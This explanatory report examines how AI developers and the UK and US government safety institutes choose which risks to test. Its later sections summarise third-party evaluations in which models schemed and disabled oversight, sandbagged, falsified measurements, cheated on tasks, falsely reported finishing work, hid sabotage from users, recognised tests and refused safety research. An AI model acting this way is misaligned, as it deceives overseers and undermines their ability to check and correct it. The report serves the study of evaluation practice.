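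An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously, defended the decision. The researcher thought usage rules were a reasonable way to deal with disinformation, and that persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and a more ambiguous risk than help with a weapon. Goldman and Kahn cite a Cornell and MIT study in which talking with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. Because the same skill can correct a false belief or plant one, a high score on a persuasion test is harder to interpret than a high score on a test of building nerve agents.

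Monitoring after release has the advantage of showing OpenAI how actual influence operations use its products. But it starts only once people have the model, and outsiders cannot inspect most of what OpenAI sees. By contrast, if a model must stay below a set threshold before release, an evaluator can check whether it does.

A broader criticism is that the new list is very short. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) compares it with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts AI risks into 24 categories, and concludes that OpenAI gives low priority to evaluating 21 of them. That number overstates the problem somewhat, because the repository covers harms of every size and OpenAI's framework covers only the most severe. The paper's stronger criticism is that, even for the other three categories, the framework lets the chief executive decide whether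 evaluations happen, who carries them out, and with what resources.

### What happened to outside testing of persuasion

OpenAI reports no outside tests of its models' persuasiveness before April 2025, and the outside work it has described for its main models since then includes none either. For GPT-5, Microsoft's red team examined psychosocial harms, which overlap with persuasion but chiefly concern a model's effect on its own users. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI assigned four outside organisations to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

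The revision therefore ended OpenAI's regular persuasion ratings and the prospect of an outside audit, but it did not end any existing outside test. Academics can still study how persuasive released chatbots are without an invitation. But their results come too late to affect the decision to release the model, and OpenAI no longer has a persuasion threshold to compare them against.

Outside testing of the other risks also became less certain. OpenAI promised audits in 2023, but now says it will work with third parties only if it judges that a release warrants deeper testing of a Tracked Category, and only where feasible. Keeping persuasion on the list would not have guaranteed an outside test, since AI self-improvement remained on it and OpenAI reports no outside test of that capability for GPT-5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

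### The 2026 revisions

OpenAI brought persuasion back in another form in May 2026, when its *Frontier Governance Framework* listed harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, beside cyber, CBRN and loss of control. The document explains how the company meets its obligations under California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice, and it lists harmful manipulation because the code names it as a risk. It also sets a much lower bar for severity than the Preparedness Framework, counting incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

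Testing changed little in practice. OpenAI sets three capability tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, and it describes its approach as "exploratory". It estimates the probability and severity of harm from the other risks, but argues that monitoring for manipulation after release may work better than evaluating the model beforehand. Input from outside experts is optional for every risk. An outside evaluator could therefore test a model for manipulation, but OpenAI has not published a threshold for how much ability is too much. When it released the document, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

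In August 2026 OpenAI said it was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had concluded the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. The reasons for the rewrite were the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the "Critical" level in cyber, neither of which concerns persuasion. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the framework dates from 2023, although OpenAI replaced its list of risks in 2025.

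In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached "Critical". When *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached that level, it still linked to the April 2025 announcement. An earlier OpenAI statement about Astra suggests how completely the company had dropped persuasion from the framework. It said that OpenAI had published the framework in 2023, well before models approached their current biological, chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities, but it did not mention persuasion, the fourth risk OpenAI tracked at the time.

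### Other companies' lists

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It has since reported outside work on the subject for Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon. The new threshold may have encouraged this work, but it was not the only cause, because outsiders had already tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for "societal risk". The outside tests of Gemini 3 Pro also did not address the threshold directly. Only Google's internal study measured the model's effect on people's beliefs and behaviour. That study and OpenAI's own work on GPT-4o show that a company can test persuasion before release, though a controlled experiment may poorly predict the effects of a real campaign.

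Outside testing of a risk can continue after a company moves it to a lower tier. METR examined rogue replication in GPT-5 four months after OpenAI made autonomous replication a Research Category, and Apollo later tested the GPT-5.6 models for sandbagging, which is in the same tier. Both received outside attention while AI self-improvement, a tracked risk, lost it. When a company reclassifies a risk because it cannot measure that risk well, there is a good argument for bringing in more outsiders, since specialists may have better methods. But OpenAI's commitment on third-party capability testing covers only Tracked Categories, so outside work on other risks depends more on the company's goodwill.

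Anthropic included cyber operations in its framework but had set no formal capability threshold for them when UK AISI tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5 for hacking ability. Such tests can inform Anthropic's judgement and warn the public, but no score obliges the company under its framework to add safeguards or delay a release. Without a threshold, outsiders also have a hard time showing that the company has reached the wrong conclusion.

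In 2026 Anthropic kept novel weapons and AI research automation on its list but rewrote the thresholds for both. Such a change is easy to miss in a table of risk domains because the heading stays the same. It can also make earlier outside results less useful. The old weapons threshold covered significant help, while the new one requires that a model can replace scarce experts, so a test designed for the old threshold may not show whether a model meets the new one. The case for an outside evaluator is especially strong here because a developer that moves a threshold while its models are approaching it has a conflict of interest, and an outsider could judge the same model against both versions.

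In December 2025, Meta's framework covered only cyber, chemical and biological risks. Its 2026 assessment of Muse Spark also covered loss of control, which Apollo tested. Meta had reported no outside tests for Llama 4, so it expanded both its list of risks and its use of outside evaluators at the same time. One change did not necessarily cause the other, because Meta also engaged several outside organisations on biology, which was already on its list.

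### How well the frameworks identify risks

The most detailed comparison of these documents is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. It scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. For each of the 780 scores, the researchers published supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

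Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for risk identification was 16%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best performer on every criterion. For risk identification this was 47%, about three times the median.

Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks. They focused on fixed categories such as CBRN and cyber and had no process for finding new ones. OpenAI's 2023 framework included a standing search for "unknown unknowns", but neither its tracked list nor its research list from 2025 has a corresponding entry. A company that hires outside specialists only for the risks on its list is unlikely to learn from them that the list is incomplete.

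Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. They argue that companies should publish a log of changes with reasons, because otherwise outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat. OpenAI did publish a log in April 2025. It explained the nuclear change specifically enough for readers to assess, but was much less specific about persuasion.

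Low scores partly reflect the demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. The scoring also involves judgement, and it measures companies' written commitments, which may differ from what they do. A company that hires capable testers without promising to do so could score badly, while one that makes a written promise can get credit before keeping it. OpenAI promised independent audits in 2023, but no audit of its persuasion results was ever published.

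## The UK and US government institutes and their national security priorities

UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes, set their own testing priorities, and both concentrate on threats to national security. A company that works with them has less say over which risks they test than it has with a private evaluator. Ministers and officials have changed the institutes' priorities since 2023, just as OpenAI has changed its list of tracked risks.

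### How the institutes get access

Neither institute can compel a company to provide a model, so both rely on voluntary agreements. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody at an AI company has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, the US institute. UK AISI started work in November 2023 and was soon testing models before and after release. The US institute announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The two institutes share research under a memorandum of understanding and have run joint tests.

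Before the government renamed it, UK AISI described the access it needs in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. All of this access depends on the company's consent. The institute wants both a helpful-only version of the model and the version the public will get, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and the means to train the model further. It also wants to talk to the company's own testers, see their results, and have guarantees that the company will not record its test questions.

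CAISI asks for similar access. Developers often give it models with reduced or no safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

### How UK AISI chooses what to test

In its first year, UK AISI chose to focus its testing on models likely to match or surpass the best existing systems. It suggested the amount of computation used in training as one way to identify them. It acknowledged that this approach could miss other dangerous systems, such as a weaker model with poor safeguards and many users.

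To choose risks, UK AISI asked which could do the greatest harm, where government expertise would add something, and what other testers were not already doing. This led to four areas:

- **Misuse** meant help with chemical or biological weapons and with cyberattacks.
- **Societal impacts** included the manipulation of people's beliefs and whether a model's advice was safe.
- **Autonomous systems** concerned models that act on their own in ways that might limit human oversight.
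- **Safeguards** meant the strength of a model's protections against attempts to get around them.

UK AISI planned three levels of testing. Automated tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. If these suggested a significant jump in ability, staff would spend another week or two on manual work, such as devising new attacks. In the most serious cases, experts would probe the model extensively over several weeks, possibly alongside trials with human participants. UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is less time than it had planned for automated tests with quality checks and a report.

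UK AISI staff also design their tests, and draft the form of the report, before they receive the model. This saves time and makes it harder to adjust the method to fit the results. But it also largely settles the scope of a test before anyone there has used the model. The prepared tests may miss an unexpected ability, and there may be no time to design new tests.

### The UK remit before and after the renaming

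The British government founded the institute in 2023 to tackle security risks, such as AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons, and the possible loss of control of a superintelligent AI. The institute also had "a partial focus" on societal risks such as misinformation and bias, according to Meyer (2025). In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced a narrower remit.

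| Subject | Before the renaming | Remit from February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Priority | Priority |
| Crime | A growing part of work on societal impacts | Priority, with a dedicated team |
| Loss of control | Included | Included as a future risk |
| Manipulation and unsafe advice | Included in societal impacts | Not mentioned |
| Bias | Part of the founding remit | Excluded |

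Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. The institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which Kyle's department would address through two other programmes. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports work to reduce discrimination, and the other programme promotes AI assurance, meaning ways to check that organisations adopt AI safely. Kyle did not suggest that either would test frontier models before release.

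In a statement to the UK Parliament, Kyle said the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". Fortune (2025) reported that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, had also said publicly that it had focused on security from the start. The founding remit partly contradicts this, because it covered bias. But UK AISI's earlier account of its testing partly supports Kyle and Hogarth. It does not mention bias among the subjects tested, and according to that account, the societal impacts team had already begun to consider criminal misuse and social destabilisation. The renaming may have ended the prospect of public testing for bias more than any existing tests.

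The institute's remit still included loss of control. Kyle wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the government must not ignore this. UK AISI has since tested several Claude and GPT models for misalignment, so it treats security as more than protection against terrorists and hackers.

### The US institute from 2024 to 2026

The 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI led to the joint tests of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. These tests covered biology, cyber, and AI development, which is closely related to AI research automation.

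In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directed CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and to examine foreign AI systems for security flaws, hidden backdoors and malign influence.

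The words "such as" allow for other subjects, but "demonstrable" favours risks that testers can already show in an experiment. An evaluator can show that a model exploits a software flaw much more easily than that a future model would escape human control, or that AI research automation would outpace a company's safety work. The named priorities omit AI development, which the institute had tested in 2024.

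Supporters saw more continuity than change. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (quoted by MacKenzie, writing for ARI). Both the 2024 and 2025 lists include biology and cyber, and CAISI continued to test models before release. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reports that CAISI would keep evaluating safety and vulnerabilities but give more attention to AI's commercial potential.

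CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The new agreements allow testing in classified environments, whereas the 2025 statement had put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations. The tests cover each model's national security risks and capabilities, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

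The public cannot see exactly what the companies agreed to. The announcement does not specify which domains each agreement covers or whether a company may decline a particular test. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed its web page about the three new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer.

### What Executive Order 14409 adds

President Trump created a separate route for government testing on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order is almost entirely about cybersecurity. Most of its instructions concern protecting government systems and infrastructure, and one section deals with frontier models.

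In that section, the president gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code security, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Developers can also help select these partners, who get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

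Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House finished the framework by its August deadline. The White House had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

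Thirty days would be far longer than the three days Apollo had for GPT-6 Astra. But the threshold for a covered frontier model depends only on cyber capability, so a model that could greatly help a biologist make a pathogen but had modest hacking skills would not be covered. CAISI could still test it under a separate agreement.

This narrow scope fits the order's purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Early access gives defenders time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can use the same model. That is a good reason to put cyber risks first, but testing for them is not a general test of whether a model is safe to release.

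Secrecy has advantages, because a public cyber test might teach attackers useful methods, and developers could train their models to score well on it. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the NSA has measured the right abilities or set a sensible threshold.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. In the federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. These centres have secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision.

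Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, because the order has none. Without them, an infrastructure company cannot tell why the government and a developer chose a competitor for early access.

The proposal would make it more likely that someone notices a technical error in the NSA's work. It would also take time and money, though Liu considers this manageable because the centres already work under defence contracts. Those contracts make the centres more independent of AI companies than of the government. Even with an extra assessor, the classified process would still cover only cyber.

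### What the institutes have tested

The table gives examples of tests that company documents and official statements link to particular models. It leaves out the institutes' general research, which may cover more subjects.

| Risk domain | UK AISI | CAISI or its predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | o1, GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5, Kimi K3 | o1, GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 |
| Biology or chemistry | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), o1, GPT-5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), o1, GPT-5, GPT-5.5 |
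| AI development | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), o1 |
| Misalignment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra | None reported |
| Political content | None reported | Chinese models only |
| Bias and discrimination | None reported | None reported |
| Emotional dependence and other psychological harm | None reported | None reported |

Both institutes have worked on cyber and biology, in line with their stated priorities. They differ most on misalignment. UK AISI regularly tests for it, while no public document reports a CAISI test of it. CAISI has the expertise, since its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's work on aligning models. Its official priorities may better explain the difference, though it may also have run misalignment tests that nobody has published.

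Neither institute is reported to have tested a later OpenAI or Anthropic model for AI research automation. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra therefore have no reported test for this risk by either government or private evaluators.

An institute's priorities can also affect what it tests within a domain. CAISI's biology test of GPT-5.5 examined the model's help for experts. An evaluator focused on public health might instead test what the model would do for a careless amateur. A system card would list both tests under "biology", but a good result on one would not imply a good result on the other.

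Nuclear and radiological weapons are missing from the table because public accounts of the two institutes' tests do not mention them. This is only weak evidence that nobody in government works on these risks, because such work would probably be secret and CAISI coordinates with the Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories.

No government body is reported to test for bias, discrimination or psychological harm. On political persuasion, UK AISI used to include the manipulation of beliefs in its tests, and Kyle's letter leaves open whether it will continue to. In the US, the AI Action Plan directed CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party messages. That work concerns the political content of a model's answers more than their persuasiveness, and the directive does not apply to American models.

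### A tester that stopped publishing

Trump administration officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause its public reports while they implemented the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites anonymous sources in the Wall Street Journal. CAISI and UK AISI still released a preliminary assessment in July of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

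CAISI has stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, asked Lutnick why in August, a year after the administration had made the subject a priority. So an institute may have a subject in its remit without publishing results on it.

CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns became director in April 2026. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of NIST has since filled the post temporarily. By November CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name follows a presidential order to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" across the executive branch (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces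 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026).

Two former officials said the government had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The article gives no example of an altered finding, but outsiders would have difficulty spotting one without published reports.

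### The case for concentrating on security

Governments have knowledge that other testers cannot easily obtain. A realistic test of a weapons risk depends on knowing how an attack might work, who might attempt it and what currently stops them. A private evaluator might test a less important step in making a weapon because its staff do not know which step is hardest. UK AISI notes that detailed work on such risks often requires highly sensitive information. It works with the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, while CAISI leads a group of experts from across the US government.

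Some tests could also be dangerous if the wrong people obtained the results, because evaluators may learn how to remove a model's safeguards or may produce a more dangerous version of it. UK AISI limits information to the staff who need it and uses code names for companies and tests. These precautions are expensive for a small non-profit, and they do not prevent every accident. During UK AISI's test of Mythos 5, the model affected real organisations.

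Staff shortages strengthen the argument for a narrow focus, especially in the US. CAISI's regular funding is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer also counts a government loan, which brings CAISI's 2026 funding to about $15 million, and UK AISI's budget is almost six times that. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff. If CAISI had to cover discrimination and consumer harm with its present resources, it would probably do less work on weapons, where fewer outsiders could replace it.

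In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI credits the UK and US institutes with concrete improvements to its systems, through their tests of capabilities and of safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI has an interest in presenting its partnerships as useful, but fixing a weakness that a government tester found is a real benefit even if the public never hears the details.

### The case against

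A narrow focus leaves some harms without a public tester. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, as saying he was "deeply concerned" about the change in the UK. Other experts worried that the government was moving from "safety" towards "national security". A biased model can treat many people unfairly without causing a catastrophe, so a tester that looks only for catastrophes is unlikely to measure that unfairness.

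Academics can study bias and many other harms to users without classified information, by testing a model once it is public, as defenders of the institutes' priorities can point out. But as with persuasion, the results come after the release decision, and academics have no official standing to ask the company for the version without safeguards or for its own results.

UK AISI's principle of avoiding duplication also gives it some reason to test for risks such as discrimination. Three outside organisations tested GPT-5.5's hacking ability, while none is reported to have tested it for discrimination. Another cyber test may still be worth more than a discrimination test, because the possible harm is greater and the institutes know things that private firms don't. But avoiding duplication isn't a reason to run one, since cyber is among the domains with the most outside testers.

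The AI Now Institute, which researches the social consequences of AI, raised a different objection to the British change. It saw the partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory as a sign that the government was moving towards using frontier AI in defence, and warned that cyber vulnerabilities in these systems could threaten national security. A government that wants to use a company's models has reasons to test them carefully, but also to stay on good terms with the company. Around the time of the renaming, the UK signed a major deal with Anthropic, whose models UK AISI tests.

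Priorities also change with governments. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Trump cancelled an order by President Biden on his first day back in office in January 2025. The order had called for new safety standards for large AI systems and a report on risks to consumers and workers. In Britain, a Conservative government founded the institute in 2023, and the Labour government elected in 2024 narrowed its remit. A future government could make bias or consumer harm a priority again, but companies would have released many models by then.

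The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before Congress in 2026, would give CAISI a basis in law and increase its funding to $20 million, the most that a House spending ceiling then allowed. The legal basis would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre, but officials could still change its testing priorities within any limits the law set.

### Who chooses the risk

When CAISI tests whether a model can help with chemical weapons, the government has chosen that domain, not the company, for reasons that apply to every developer. This removes one possible source of bias, because a company cannot steer CAISI away from a weak area by hiring a different specialist. A company can still decline to provide a model, restrict which version is tested, or provide the model only after release, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

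The line between the two roles is not always clear. For example, OpenAI supplied the harmful requests for UK AISI's safeguard test of GPT-5.5. For GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI worked on alignment and monitorability before release and planned cyber tests for later. It is unclear from the public documents whether the institute preferred this order, OpenAI requested it, or the schedule required it. A government institute's inclusion in a system card therefore doesn't show that it freely chose what to test.

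Companies and governments also tend to choose the same risks. The main developers and both institutes all list biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Government tests therefore mostly add a better-informed check on risks that the companies already track. UK AISI's work on misalignment is the main exception, because neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's 2025 framework listed misalignment as a separate tracked risk.

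A government that can stop a release may not base its decision on its own tests. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI appears to have tested the technology days earlier, but Transformer reports that those tests had little influence on the outcome, which depended mainly on a contest among senior officials and business leaders with access to the president.

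## Outside tests of scheming and misalignment

Most outside testing concerns what a model can do. Apollo Research and UK AISI also test what models tend to do, such as whether a model will, without being asked, deceive its users, sabotage research or hide its abilities. Such tests matter more as models become more capable, but their results also become harder to trust.

### Why tendencies matter more as models improve

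While models were weak, developers could use capability tests alone to argue that a release was safe, because a model that cannot break into a power company's network will not do so, whatever its tendencies. Once a model has a dangerous ability, safety depends on whether it tends to use that ability harmfully and whether safeguards would stop it.

Anthropic made arguments about both disposition and capability for Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's (2026) summary, Anthropic argued that its assessment had found no dangerous and coherent misaligned goals, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals. Anthropic also claimed that the model's limited ability to reason secretly and carry out complex plans made ambitious harm very difficult under the company's monitoring. The claim about goals concerns disposition, but it depends on a claim about capability, because finding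 no bad goals is reassuring only if the model could not have hidden them.

OpenAI's emphasis shifted during 2026. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reported no evidence that the model had the misaligned tendencies or the long-range autonomy needed to sabotage research inside the company. By September, OpenAI was describing alignment as the main way to prevent misaligned behaviour by GPT-6 Astra, with monitoring as an additional layer. Astra had worked on a single hacking task for more than a day, so a claim that it lacked autonomy would have been much harder to defend.

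Apollo's conclusions have changed in a similar way. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its tests and main findings, describes GPT-4o in August 2024 as unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, and describes GPT-5.2 in December 2025 in much the same terms. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo's overall finding is that there was no evidence of substantially higher risk than from the earlier models it used as baselines. This is a weaker assurance, because if each model is slightly riskier than the one before, every comparison can come out well while the risk keeps growing.

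Even an evaluator interested only in capability has to consider a model's tendencies, because a model that deliberately underperforms will seem weaker than it is, and cheating also distorts results. According to OpenAI, METR detected so much cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's software tasks that it did not consider the resulting time horizon a robust measurement. The model exploited faults in the test environment or used strategies that the task prohibited. METR had to rely on other test results and on OpenAI's reports of internal incidents when it judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research.

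At present, safeguards are a poor reason to stop testing models' dispositions. If monitoring reliably caught sabotage, a model's dispositions would matter less, and the effort could go into safeguards instead. UK AISI found some support for this approach in GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that could read the model's reasoning remained effective, although monitors that saw only its actions were much less reliable. But OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

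### Apollo's tests from o1 to Claude Sonnet 4.5

In 2024, Apollo tested o1 in simulated tasks where the model's goal conflicted with other people's aims. Apollo checked whether the model would switch off oversight, copy itself elsewhere, manipulate data, or deny its actions when asked about them later. It found that o1 was capable of basic scheming and used it as a strategy. This finding was public when OpenAI released the model in December 2024.

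The o1 result was mainly evidence that the model could scheme. In a study of six frontier models published the same day, Apollo found that several could scheme when strongly nudged to pursue a goal. Few users give a model such single-minded instructions, so the tests could not show how often o1 would scheme in ordinary use. The same limit applies to tests of later models. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo found that the goals in the developer's standing instructions significantly affected how deceptively GPT-5 behaved.

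In May 2025 Apollo reported that it had tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage, scheming, strategic deception and sandbagging. The snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. Testing an early version gives a developer time to respond to a bad result, but the public learns less about the released model. An outsider would have to test the final version as well to find out whether the developer had fixed the problem.

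GPT-5 was less deceptive than o3 in Apollo's tests, but it gave auditors falsified measurements to avoid regulatory violations and broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools. It also deliberately underperformed to keep capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. These are bad signs in a model meant to work unsupervised, but Apollo designed the tests to elicit this behavior.

Apollo's results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 were harder to interpret because the snapshot it tested sometimes underperformed strategically and showed strong evaluation awareness. A model with both tendencies could underperform on the tests that a company uses to decide which safeguards the model needs. UK AISI also found evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5, and later used the model as a baseline for its successors.

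### UK AISI's tests for research sabotage

Anthropic invited UK AISI to test Claude Opus 4.6 for misalignment and let the institute choose which behaviours to examine. UK AISI tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research while working inside an AI company. It had three working days with an early snapshot of the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 includes the institute's summary, which reports no sabotage and compares the model with two predecessors.

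| UK AISI's measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being tested | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picked out the test from two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Refused to help with safety research | 62% | 60% | 26% |

When UK AISI asked the models directly, Opus 4.6 was better than the older models at telling tests from real use. Anthropic also concluded from its own work that the model was good at recognising tests but did not consistently mention it. A tester who only read what the models wrote might instead have concluded from the first row that evaluation awareness had fallen by about four-fifths.

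The refusals matter because a model can hold back safety research without deceiving anyone. The older models sometimes cited ethical objections to research on reducing evaluation awareness or self-preservation. Opus 4.6 refused much less often, and when it disapproved of the research, it often completed the work anyway. It still refused safety tasks more often than when the same tasks had a general research purpose.

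Anthropic asked UK AISI to test Opus 4.6 for misalignment, a broad subject, but UK AISI could cover only a small part of it in three days. The institute warned that it had tested a limited number of scenarios and only one route to harm, sabotaging safety research. A reader who knew only that it had tested the model for misalignment would therefore overestimate the scope of the tests.

To study rare behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol, UK AISI added a test that placed the model partway through tasks where sabotage was already under way. The model never began sabotage itself, but it actively continued it in about 1% of these cases, the same rate as GPT-5.5 and half that of GPT-5.4. In 76% of the cases where it continued, it discussed the sabotage in its reasoning but did not disclose it to the user. The comparison with earlier models is uncertain because UK AISI could read the full reasoning only for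 GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Apollo's results for GPT-5.5

Apollo tested a version of GPT-5.5 that was representative of the final model, which makes the results more relevant to the release than those for the early Opus 4 snapshot. The main findings were mixed:

- **Sandbagging.** GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model in Apollo's tests that did not sandbag on any task of this type. When Apollo gave it a reason to score below 50% on one test, it scored 99.6%.
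- **Lying about work.** The model falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of attempts, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. Apollo saw no deceptive actions in its other tests of covert behaviour.
- **Ability to sabotage.** Its average score was 0.67, compared with 0.61 and 0.55 for the strongest earlier versions. It also beat people on every hard task for which Apollo had human results.

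Apollo could not tell from GPT-5.5's good sandbagging result whether the model would also be honest when unaware of a test. In 52% of the attempts where Apollo gave the model a reason to do badly, its reasoning showed at least moderate awareness of an alignment test, compared with 0% without that incentive. In some of its reasoning, the model explicitly described the exercise as a sandbagging or deception test.

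Apollo's overall judgement was that it had found no evidence of substantially higher risk in GPT-5.5 than in earlier models, and OpenAI released the model with that judgement. OpenAI listed Apollo's work under sandbagging, one of its Research Categories, so its framework would not have required a delay even if the results had been much worse. With no threshold for lying, neither Apollo nor the public can say what level would have been unacceptable.

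### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for misalignment. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed their models' external safeguards for the tests. They wanted to find out how often the models departed from aligned behaviour, mostly in unusual situations, and did not intend to rank the models directly.

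Both companies used SHADE-Arena, a set of tests in which a model tries to carry out a harmful side task while doing legitimate work. Claude models succeeded more often at subtle sabotage. The tests measure capability, so this result does not imply that Claude models are more inclined to sabotage.

A rival developer brings skilled staff, its own test tools and plenty of computing power to an evaluation, and it does not depend on the other company for income. But it has a commercial interest in finding faults, and when two companies test each other, both have a reason to be lenient. Publishing the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them would reduce both concerns.

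The exchange covered only models that were already public, so it could not affect their release. Anthropic left out o3-pro because the model did not work with the interface that Anthropic's test tools supported best. An outsider might mistake this omission for a judgement about risk.

### The problem of evaluation awareness

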